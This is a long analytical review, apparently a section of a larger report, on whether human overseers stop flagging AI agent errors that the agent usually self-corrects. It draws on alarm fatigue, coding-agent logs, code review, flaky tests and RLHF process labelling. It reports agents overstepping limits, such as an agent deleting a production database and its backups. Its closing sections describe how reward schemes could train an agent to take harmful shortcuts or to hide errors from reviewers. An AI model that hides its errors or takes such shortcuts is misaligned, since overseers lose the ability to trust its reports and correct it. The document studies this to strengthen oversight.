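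Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that they left more true alerts unanswered or responded more slowly. A companion analysis by Wickens, Rice and colleagues, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), found that aircraft also did not come too close more often at these centres. With only five centres to compare, a modest effect could have gone undetected.

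Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens, and they often changed a flight path before the alert sounded, using the alert as a backup to their own judgement. A nurse outside a closed room has to rely much more on the monitor. Controllers also relied more on the system when a conflict was hard to picture, yet they were less likely to act on its alerts in those cases. Similarly, a developer who understands the code may recognise a dangerous edit even after many harmless ones, but will be less protected against an error that is hard to see.

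Other figures from air traffic control show how hard it is to tell which alerts people were right to ignore. *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), by the same researchers, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft cruising between airports were unnecessary. The researchers based this estimate partly on how often controllers responded, so they could have counted alerts that controllers wrongly ignored as unnecessary.

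Controllers may also need enough true alerts to avoid a cry-wolf effect. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system as false. Controllers there had almost no chance to see a true alert, so the results from centres where roughly half the alerts were true may not apply to them.

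### Fleeting and chattering alarms

Engineers who run chemical plants and power stations distinguish two kinds of short-lived alarm. A fleeting alarm clears before the operator can do anything and does not soon return. A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly in a short time, often because a measurement hovers around the alarm limit.

Alarms that clear without action conflict with the purpose of an alarm. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* quotes a definition in which an alarm indicates a condition "requiring a response", and it lists small fluctuations among the common causes of nuisance alarms. If nobody can or should respond to an alarm, its design is at fault, and engineers may add a short delay before it sounds. On this view, operators who ignore fleeting alarms have not become careless.

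For agents, this distinction helps separate one harmless mistake from a recurring fault. An agent that edits the wrong file once and reverts the change two steps later resembles a fleeting alarm, while one that keeps returning to the wrong file resembles a chattering alarm. Duan and colleagues counted each return as a new error, so an agent that makes the same mistake ten times and repairs it nine times would have a self-correction rate of 90% by their method, even though the cause of the mistake remained.

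A run of brief alarms can be informative even when none of them needs a response. Joshi and colleagues note that low-oxygen alarms often come in clusters, which suggests that a baby's body is slow to restore its oxygen level. A nurse who considered each ten-second dip separately could miss this, as an overseer who stops recording brief AI errors could miss a similar pattern.

### From alarms to an agent's errors

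Nurses and controllers adjust their responses to the type of alarm, the situation and recent experience. Overseers of AI probably do the same with errors, but with poorer information. Nurses spend years learning how patients' conditions develop. Their monitors also use colour and sound to distinguish critical alarms from mild ones, whereas an agent's log seldom marks an error as serious.

The largest difference between hospital alarms and AI errors is still that an alarm alerts staff automatically, whereas a person has to notice an AI error before flagging it. A hospital's response rate therefore can't be used to estimate how many AI errors people would flag.

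Alarms also make it safer to wait. The monitor shows the nurse whether the baby's oxygen has recovered or is still low, and the system in the Dutch unit repeated an alarm when the condition lasted 45 seconds without a response. A developer who waits for an agent to revert an edit usually gets no signal either way and has to remember to check again.

The parallel is closer when software monitors the agent and alerts a person to suspected errors. ReCoF, the program Duan and colleagues built, could be used this way to warn of errors it predicts will persist. About three in ten of those warnings would be about errors the agent later corrected, a much smaller share than in the hospital records, but people would still have to learn which warnings to take seriously.

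## Usage records of coding agents and code review

Coding agents log what their users approve, refuse and interrupt, sometimes over hundreds of sessions. Analysts can use these logs to see how oversight changes with experience, which they cannot do in an hour-long experiment. But they can rarely tell from the logs which errors a user noticed.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

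Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

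Anthropic suggests that new users check each action in advance and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Learning to stay silent would make experienced users interrupt less, but this difference in supervision could have the opposite effect. Experienced users also get more chances to see the agent correct itself, so learned non-intervention should appear in them first.

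But many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Anthropic does not say which of these reasons became more common with experience.

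Counting interruptions per turn could also hide a decline in oversight. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt led to about five actions in novices' sessions and 12 in experts' sessions. The study classified people by how well they understood the task, not by how long they had used the tool. But if experienced users' turns were longer than new users' by the same ratio, interruptions would have fallen from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions.

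Users also object by refusing approval prompts, which they do about 3% of the time. If a turn contained five prompts and each refusal were independent, the user would refuse at least one in 14% of turns. People who switch the prompts off can no longer refuse them, so they may object less overall even if they interrupt more.

The comparison also depends on who keeps using the tool. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February 2026 averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have interrupted often from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steer new users towards approving each action.

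Even a real increase in interruptions would not show that people catch the right errors. A developer might stop the agent every time a test hangs but never check which file it edited, and so interrupt often while missing edits to the wrong file.

### When fewer interventions mean a better agent

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

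Interventions fell to 61% of their earlier level, but Anthropic did not count the errors, so staff may have been acting on a larger or smaller share of them than before. If every intervention responds to an error, the number of interventions equals the number of errors multiplied by the share that staff act on. Staff therefore acted on a 22% larger share if errors fell by half, but a 24% smaller share if errors fell by only a fifth.

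A better model could easily explain the whole decline. In Duan and colleagues' desktop runs, the newer Claude model made a third as many persisting errors per run as the older one.

The growing length of the longest turns suggests that users' trust was increasing. The top 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The growth was steady, whereas Anthropic would have expected sharp jumps at each model release if better models were the only cause. But people may take weeks to switch to a new model or to give it harder work, which would smooth out the jumps.

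### Plans and commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to take an action, but Anthropic's August 2026 figures show that they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Users evidently consider plans more carefully than actions.

Focusing more on an agent's plans than on their execution could be a sensible use of people's attention. According to Anthropic's June study, people make about 70% of the planning decisions in a typical session but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. They usually know what they want built, and an agent is less likely to discover that it has misunderstood them than that it has mistyped a command. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work because the agent has not started to carry it out.

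The two rates do not measure attention directly, though. If only 3% of commands deserved a refusal, a perfectly careful user would refuse 3%. A user may also reject a good plan after thinking of a better one. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers provides stronger evidence that people overlook dangerous commands, because most of the testers approved a dangerous command.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users still receive.

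A broad permission rule can stop a developer from reviewing later commands, even if the rule was reasonable when it was set. A developer who has seen an agent run fifty harmless Python scripts may allow all Python commands. If a later script deletes customer records, the log will contain no approval for that script, because the developer had allowed all Python commands weeks earlier.

People are also less involved in complicated work. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of the actions agents took through its programming interface on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so this gap would exist even if nobody had become less vigilant.

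### Why people step in

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* asked people why they intervened in an agent's work. Twenty participants each completed 20 web tasks, such as finding the trade-in value of a video game, with an agent that used GPT-4o. They could pause the agent or take over at any time. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 sessions. Participants who intervened at least once did so at about one step in seven.

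Some interventions corrected a plain mistake, such as clicking the wrong element or repeating an action that did nothing. In others, the agent had ignored a price limit or made a choice the user disliked but had not ruled out. Participants often realised they cared about a brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choose another. Users also took over when the agent struggled with a menu or a test meant to keep bots out.

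Waiting might have resolved some of the repeated clicks, but not the unspoken preferences.

The researchers grouped participants by how often, how much and how late in the task they intervened, and by whether they gave control back to the agent. "Hands-off" users almost never intervened. "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and alternated with the agent. "Collaborative" users intervened briefly and earlier, and consistently gave control back.

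The hands-off users may have learned not to intervene, but they could equally have been satisfied, distracted or keen to finish a task that paid 50 cents. The styles describe each person's behaviour across all 20 tasks, so they don't show whether it changed between the first and the last. The researchers also chose in advance to sort the 20 people into four groups, so the number of styles means little. Participants could attempt a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, which may have removed sessions where staying silent turned out badly.

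The researchers trained a model to predict interventions from the earlier actions, the current page and the agent's next proposed step. It identified only 22% of the steps at which people intervened, and half of the interventions it predicted did not happen. More training data might help, but the logs do not record users' unspoken preferences. For a similar reason, it would be hard to tell from these logs whether a user's silence was deliberate.

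### Incidents with no time to intervene

Waiting for an AI to correct its own error is reasonable only when the overseer will still have time to act if it doesn't. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI systems, from chatbots to coding agents. In 60 of them, people could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of these 60, the system was acting highly autonomously.

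In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds. Most self-corrections take a few steps, but this agent's first step caused the damage. Even a long record of self-correction is no reason to let an agent attempt something it cannot undo.

Even a determined overseer could not have intervened in time in these 60 incidents, so they are not evidence that overseers learn not to intervene. In another 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later work or other people. One agent wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw. The reports do not show whether someone would have checked more carefully if earlier code had been worse.

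A Tesla crash comes closer to showing a learned habit. The driver, who had used Autopilot regularly for months, died when the car drove under a truck. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the final trip, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds, despite 13 warnings. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a habit built over months of the system working as expected. This is a single case, and it looks more like automation complacency than not reporting an error the driver had noticed.

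Such collections also contain only failures. People do not report the many times an agent repaired its own mistake, so the incidents cannot show how often waiting was the right choice.

### Reviewing twice as many changes

In code review, the author submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can comment on and approve.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Code review also changed considerably during the study.

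| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Rising workload explains much of the fall in human comments. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while its reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and approved about twice as many as before without comment. If reviewers had learned that objecting was pointless, we would expect them to have commented on fewer than three. However, the median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so a similar number of comments had to cover far more code.

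Reviewers did not check AI-written changes less closely either. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than the others and were just as likely to get a human review. The company may have used AI for different kinds of changes, so this does not establish that AI authorship made reviewers more careful.

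The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. This is only mildly reassuring, because a revert is itself a kind of flag that requires somebody to notice the error first. If people stopped noticing or reporting errors, the revert rate could stay flat while the code got worse. He and colleagues also note that reverts miss many defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain.

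#### Open-source projects

Public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub provide much larger samples. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. People took part in reviewing only about 16%.

Those figures are weak evidence about attitudes to AI without a comparison. Duma's team also looked at projects that had pull requests from both agents and people.

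| In the same projects | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Review involving a person | 30% | 31% |
| Human comments that instruct an AI agent | 26% | 2% |

People reviewed agents' changes about as often as they reviewed other people's, so the low overall figure seems to be due more to which projects use agents than to who wrote the code. The content of the reviews differed, however. A quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed check. Duma and colleagues separate these instructions from ordinary review, but an instruction to fix something is still an intervention.

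Projects accept many changes by agents without visible discussion. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 accepted pull requests, of which 79% showed no feedback that led to changes and no edits by a reviewer. The results varied widely by tool, with human involvement visible in 29 of 49 accepted pull requests from GitHub's Copilot but only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Codex users may have corrected the agent in private before submitting its work, in which case the public record would not show their objections.

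People who use agents heavily may also have had less of their code reviewed to begin with. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public projects of AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. For "fleet operators", who run many agents, the rate fell below 30%. But this category's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests. A preference for working fast may explain both the use of agents and the lack of review.

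Other evidence suggests closer scrutiny of agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Agents' changes may also be less likely than people's to be merged without a reviewer's approval. In five projects examined in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), 61% of people's pull requests that nobody else had approved were merged anyway, usually by the people who wrote them. Only 12% of agents' unapproved pull requests were merged, so an agent's change in these projects usually waits if the reviewer says nothing.

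#### Who wrote the comment

Even a comment under a person's name may not show that a person noticed anything. In one of those five projects, 220 of 283 pull requests by agents had a comment from a maintainer's account stating that AI agents had done the review. On 162 of those 220, it was the only comment from anyone but the author.

Developers elsewhere use AI in similar ways. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 39% to 46% of survey respondents used AI to draft review comments under human supervision, depending on the practice, and 13% to 23% let it comment on its own. As AI writes more of the comments, the total could hold steady while people flag fewer errors themselves. Approval without comment also doesn't prove that a reviewer was careless, since they may have read every line and found nothing wrong.

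### Tests that fail and then pass

Long before coding agents existed, software developers encountered problems that seemed to fix themselves. For example, a flaky test is an automated check that can both pass and fail on the same version of a program. A developer who sees one fail can run it again and, if it passes, ignore the failure.

A fault can remain in a program even when a failed test passes on a rerun and the error seems to have corrected itself. Suppose a real fault makes a test fail in 30% of runs. After one failure, a single rerun will pass 70% of the time. A developer who allows up to three reruns and accepts the first pass will let the fault through 97% of the time.

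A developer interviewed for *Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies of Flaky Tests* (2021) said, "People ignore the flaky test results because it is just a flake," but added that sometimes the product really does have a problem. *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019) reports a survey in which 73% of developers said a test is no longer fully reliable once it becomes flaky. It warns that people may then disregard the test's results and miss a real failure.

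This is close to learned non-intervention, because the developer notices the failure but has stopped responding after watching similar ones go away. However, these accounts describe what people believe happens, and neither study measured whether individual developers ignored more real faults after seeing more harmless failures.

*The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests* (Rahman and Rigby, 2018) compared the number of crash reports for builds (compiled versions) of the Firefox web browser that had passed their tests with the number for builds that had failed them.

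| Test results | Median crash reports, beta builds | Median crash reports, production builds |
|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | 2 | 2 |
| At least one test failed | 508 | 291 |
| Flaky tests | 514 | 234 |
| Tests that had failed often before | 585 | 780 |

The median of 2 is for beta and production builds combined. Builds with flaky tests had almost as many crash reports as builds with failing tests in general, so a failure that can vanish on a rerun may be nearly as strong a warning as any other. Tests that had often failed before, which developers had the most practice ignoring, were associated with the most crashes.

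Rahman and Rigby found a link between releasing builds despite failed tests and later crashes, but this doesn't show that investigating the failures would have prevented the crashes. A large, risky change could cause both test failures and crashes, and the number of crash reports also depends on how many people use a build and for how long.

A flaky test, which sometimes fails at random, can also fail because of a real fault. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023), a study of Google's Chromium browser, found that existing programs were good at identifying flaky tests, but that a team that dismissed every failure of those tests would have missed at least 76% of the new faults that testing had caught.

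Methods that judged each failure separately wrongly dismissed about 20% of the real failures and still performed poorly overall. An overseer who thinks "the agent always sorts out its file paths" is judging a whole category of errors. In Duan and colleagues' data, an error could persist even when the agent had just corrected another of the same type.

Developers can stop investigating each failure without losing the record of it. Mozilla's *Debugging Intermittent Test Failures* describes how Firefox's developers open a bug report when a test starts failing intermittently. Regular counts of further failures are then added to the report, such as five failures in 2,740 code submissions over a week. Colleagues can therefore see whether the failures become more frequent, even if developers just rerun the test and write nothing.

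## Feedback given to train AI systems

People who train an agent by reacting to it live give plenty of feedback at first and much less later. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern among visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam. They spent up to 15 minutes teaching a program to play a version of Super Mario through TAMER, a method in which an agent learns only from a person's ratings. They pressed one key to reward what the character had just done and another to punish it. Among the 498 people whose data the researchers kept, feedback rose early in training and then "decreased dramatically".

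The agents' scores rose quickly and then fell, so trainers did not give less feedback simply because the agents were improving. The scores fell because trainers moved on to harder lessons, such as picking up mushrooms, that earned no points and interfered with what the agents had already learned. Some trainers may have been tired or satisfied. Li and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Knox and colleagues made an agent perform worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed. The trainers responded with more feedback, so at least some of those who had been giving less were still watching and willing to react.

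Trainers may also adjust their feedback to what an agent can already do. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. For two rounds, one group saw the dog behave badly, another saw it behave passably and a third saw it behave well. In the third round, all three groups saw the dog take the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen the dog behave badly gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8 points, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen it behave passably and −10.8 from those who had seen it behave well.

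MacGlashan and colleagues describe "diminishing returns" as a useful teaching strategy, in which trainers gradually stop praising a good action as the agent adopts it. They model such feedback as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, given how the agent will behave afterwards, and V(s) is the average value of what the agent normally does there. Suppose the right action is worth 10 points and a mistake is worth nothing. If the agent chooses correctly half the time, V is 5, so the right action earns +5 and the mistake −5. If it chooses correctly 95% of the time, the right action earns only +0.5, while the mistake earns −9.5. Diminishing returns therefore justify silence about good work, but not about errors.

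Self-correction changes this result because Q depends on what the agent does next. If the agent repairs 90% of its mistakes and each repair lowers the score by one point, the average score after a mistake is 8.1 points. The criticism a mistake should receive then falls from 9.5 points to 1.8. Trainers who follow this rule will object only mildly to errors that the agent usually corrects, and they will be too mild about the tenth it leaves uncorrected unless they can tell which errors those are.

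### Newer evidence from robot training

Experience can also make people more demanding. For *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could push the arm towards a different hole. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of its 64 attempts for half the participants and 25% for the other half.

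Participants failed to correct 2.8% of the better robot's failures and 11.3% of the worse robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people gave the worse robot the benefit of the doubt and waited until it was clearly about to fail. People also left fewer failures uncorrected in the second half of the session than in the first. Learning not to intervene would have had the opposite effect. But the robot's failures did not correct themselves, and participants believed they would earn more if it succeeded more often, so experience gave them good reason to step in.

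In a version of the experiment that came closer to self-correction, 20 of the participants saw the robot arm first move towards holes it was not going to use, so its path could look wrong at first and later prove correct. Wang and colleagues found that this had no significant effect on how many failures people missed. The result is weak evidence against the idea that people who stop flagging self-correcting errors also stop flagging other errors, because the group was small and the robot only appeared to be making an error.

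Positive feedback about a robot's progress can lead people to teach it less. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) reports that, over five rounds of such feedback, the share of people who increased their teaching fell from 54% to 29% in one group and from 47% to 27% in another. Teaching less may be a reasonable response to hearing that the robot is doing well, so the decline does not show that people ignored errors.

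### How learning algorithms treat silence

The designers of a learning algorithm must decide how it should interpret a trainer's silence. In the museum study, the agent stopped learning until the next keypress. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, also leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged when the trainer gives no feedback.

Other algorithms treat silence as approval. In 2020, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, developed a method for robots such as self-driving cars, in which a person takes over when the car is about to go wrong and then hands back control. The method sorts the record into three kinds of moment and fits a cost function C, where a lower cost means better behaviour:

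- C(s, a) ≤ B for moments well before a takeover, which count as "good enough"
- C(s, a) > B for moments just before a takeover, which count as bad
- C(s, a) < C(s, a′) for moments when the person is driving, where a is the person's action and a′ is any alternative.

B is a fixed threshold. In a driving task, the method learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control. Spencer and colleagues compare it with HG-DAgger, an earlier method that learns only while the person is driving.

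Suppose a car starts to drift at step 11 and the trainer waits for it to steer back. The table shows what each method would learn if Spencer and colleagues' method counted the last quarter of the steps before a takeover as bad.

| Method | The car steers back on its own | The trainer takes over after step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores silence (HG-DAgger) | Nothing about the drift | How to rescue the car, but not that drifting was wrong |
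| Treats silence as approval (Spencer and colleagues) | That drifting was good enough | How to rescue the car, that steps 16–20 were bad, and that steps 11–15 were good enough |

A longer window would cover the whole drift, but it would also count good driving as bad whenever the trainer stepped in promptly. The same window can't suit both trainers who step in promptly and trainers who wait. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that such methods work well only when people intervene consistently. If a trainer gradually learns to wait longer, the method will start to classify as good the driving that it used to count as bad.

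Silence is also better evidence of approval when an agent seldom fails. Wang and colleagues conclude the opposite, reporting that 7.1% of the better robot's uncorrected attempts were failures and 4.1% of the worse robot's. Their other figures don't fit these percentages. The worse robot was due to fail in 48 of its 64 attempts, so if people missed 11.3% of those failures, about a quarter of its uncorrected attempts should have been failures. The same calculation gives about 1% for the better robot.

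Some newer methods try to account for why people stay silent. *MILE* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms use silence without modelling why the person chose not to intervene, and it models that choice.

As *Q-OIL* found, people tend to take over when a robot stalls. Its latest action was about equally good whether or not they did. The researchers therefore model the chance of a takeover as

P(takeover) = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise,

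where V estimates the robot's prospects of success, δ is the least progress that satisfies the person, and α is larger than β. Simulated trainers built this way ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real people did. Under this model, a trainer may well stay silent about an error that the robot repairs within k steps, so silence does not mean that each step was right. The study's own algorithm gives the robot a bonus for a person's corrections and otherwise learns from whether the task succeeds, so it does not count silence as approval.

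### Judging answers and judging steps

RLHF labelers who compare only finished answers may never see the errors that a model corrected along the way. Labelers who grade each step see more of these errors, and they must label every step, so they cannot just skip the ones that contain errors.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) compared feedback on each step of a solution with feedback on only the final answer, using mathematics problems. Labelers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether the final answer was correct, then used each to choose the best of many solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, the model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 72.9% of problems, compared with 63.8% for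 the model trained on final answers. Checking only the final answer gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

This dataset offers little chance to see whether labelers stop flagging errors that are later corrected, which they might do by marking them neutral instead of negative. Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first incorrect step. This kept the comparison simple, since both approaches then reveal that a solution contains a mistake, and only step labels show where it is. It also limited the labelers' work, because in the second phase of data collection the task ended at the first negative label and labelers did not have to check whether the model recovered. The researchers also chose mainly solutions with wrong final answers, which would contain few fully repaired errors.

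### Labels for the steps after an error

Many researchers still stop assessing steps at the first error. *AutoPRM* (2024) marks every later step as incorrect. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards later steps, because a calculation can be done correctly but start from a wrong number. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats all later steps as inheriting the error. In ProcessBench, a test that *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses, a model only has to find the first mistake. Stopping at the first error is also the default for labelling an agent's steps in the annotation tool Potato, according to its *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*.

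The convention works poorly for models that correct themselves. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with two rules. A step that builds on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong ("error propagation"), while a step that fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as right ("error cessation"). For example, if a model calculates 7 × 8 as 54 and adds 10 to get 64, both steps count as wrong. If it then writes that 7 × 8 is 56 and the total is 66, that step counts as right.

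Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model apply the rules, and human checkers judged 96.3% of its labels correct. They also tested three existing reward models on solutions that all reached the right answer. The table shows how often each model rated the solution as correct.

| Reward model | No errors on the way | Errors corrected on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
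| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Labels for steps after the first error seem to reduce the data needed more than they improve the final result. When Yang and colleagues used reward models to choose among 64 solutions, the model trained with these labels solved 79.2% of 500 problems. A model trained on the same solutions, but only up to the first error, solved 78.0%, and it also reached 79.2% when given extra solutions to make up for the missing labels. On 30 harder problems, the model trained with the later labels solved only one or two more.

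*AudioProcessBench* (2026) makes a finer distinction for models that reason about sound recordings. If a model falsely claims to hear a dog bark, a later step that merely restates the current reasoning can still count as correct. If a later step uses the bark to choose an answer, the labeler marks it wrong and links it to the original error. The labels record both the mistake and the later errors it caused, while marking only the first error would leave out the later ones.

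#### Automated labels that overlook corrected errors

Researchers also label steps without people, and one common method overlooks errors that a model can correct. From a given step, the model finishes the problem several times, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. With eight independent attempts, a wrong step that the model repairs with probability r passes as correct with probability

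1 − (1 − r)⁸.

Even if the model repairs the error only a quarter of the time, the step passes in 90% of cases.

To fix this, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, used a language model to look for attempts that succeeded by explicitly correcting the step in question, and stopped counting those attempts as evidence that the step was right. The labels then matched human labels better. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken detections, rose by 3.3 to 16.4 points.

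The change also affected the reward models trained on the labels. On flawed solutions to grade-school problems, a model trained on the original labels found the first mistake 33.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for one trained on the revised labels. Leaving corrected errors unmarked had made the model worse at finding errors in new solutions. Human labelers who let corrected errors pass could produce training data with the same fault, although no person had become less careful in this case.

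### Drift and fatigue among labelers

A search for studies of labeler drift found none that measured whether people stop marking errors that a model later corrects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers defined drift as a gradual shift in the criteria that labelers use, and checked for it by including the same type of comparison in most batches of work. Labelers' preferences stayed roughly constant, but they were judging finished summaries, so the check could not reveal a change in how they treated corrected steps. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit how changes in a labeler's state might distort preferences, but it treats the distortion as a possibility.

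People become less careful at other labelling tasks. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of texts. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. Long runs became more common in the same batches where agreement among the labellers fell most steeply. In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), people showed signs of fatigue after an hour.

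People's accuracy can also change in different ways. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who each labeled 200 images. One was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose these people because their accuracy changed, so they are not typical. Average accuracy across all labelers was 94.9%.

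None of these tasks involved a system that corrected itself. If RLHF labelers marked fewer errors after several weeks, the cause could be new instructions as easily as fatigue. A labeler told to stop at the first error will mark different steps from one told to judge whether the final result works.

### An error log that improves while the model stays the same

Suppose a reviewer watches an agent make 1,000 errors and correct 800 of them. At first, the reviewer flags 90% of the 200 errors that persist and 20% of those the agent corrects. Months later, the agent makes the same errors, but the reviewer flags only 60% of the persisting errors and 10% of the corrected ones.

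| | Early log | Later log |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 200 persisting errors | 180 | 120 |
| Flags on the 800 self-corrected errors | 160 | 80 |
| Total flags | 340 | 200 |
| Persisting errors without a flag | 20 | 80 |

The log shows 41% fewer errors, although the agent has not changed and the reviewer leaves four times as many persisting errors unflagged. The reviewer even appears more selective, because the share of flags that concern persisting errors rises from 53% to 60%.

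A model trained to predict the reviewer's flags would learn the reviewer's habits. If it could tell persisting errors from those that correct themselves, it would estimate a 90% chance of a flag on a persisting error after training on the early log, and 60% after training on the later one. If the agent's training then subtracted 10 points multiplied by that chance, a persisting error would lose the agent 9 points under the early log and 6 under the later one. If a shortcut gained the agent 7 points but left a persisting error, the agent would learn to avoid the shortcut under the early log and take it under the later one.

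If the model could not distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones, it would predict a 34% chance of a flag for every error when trained on the early log, and 20% when trained on the later one. The penalty for the shortcut would then be 3.4 points or 2 points, which is less than the gain from taking it in both cases. Even the early log would not deter the shortcut, because the harmless errors that the reviewer left unflagged would lower the predicted flag rate for harmful ones.

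The effect also depends on how the training algorithm handles unflagged steps. If it ignored them, it would have 120 examples of persisting errors to learn from in the later log, down from 180. If it counted them as approved, it would also learn that 80 persisting errors were acceptable, up from 20.

### The case against penalising corrected errors

A reviewer can flag every corrected error without the agent having to lose points for each one. If the agent loses 10 points for an error whether or not it fixes it, the penalty gives it no reason to fix the error and may give it a reason to hide it. Suppose reviewers notice 95% of the errors that an agent openly corrects but only 60% of those it does not mention. The agent then loses an average of 9.5 points for each error it openly corrects and 6 for each one it does not mention, so training favours silence unless the agent earns enough for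 finishing the task correctly to make up the difference.

Scoring rules can create a similar problem. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying together the reward model's estimates that each step is correct. Ten steps estimated at 98% give a score of 82%. If one of those steps is instead estimated at 10% because it contains an error that is corrected later, the score drops to 8%. A wrong solution with nine steps at 98% and one flawed step at 70% scores 58%, so it ranks above the corrected solution. Yang and colleagues use only the score at the final step, so an earlier mistake need not lower the score of a solution that later corrects it.

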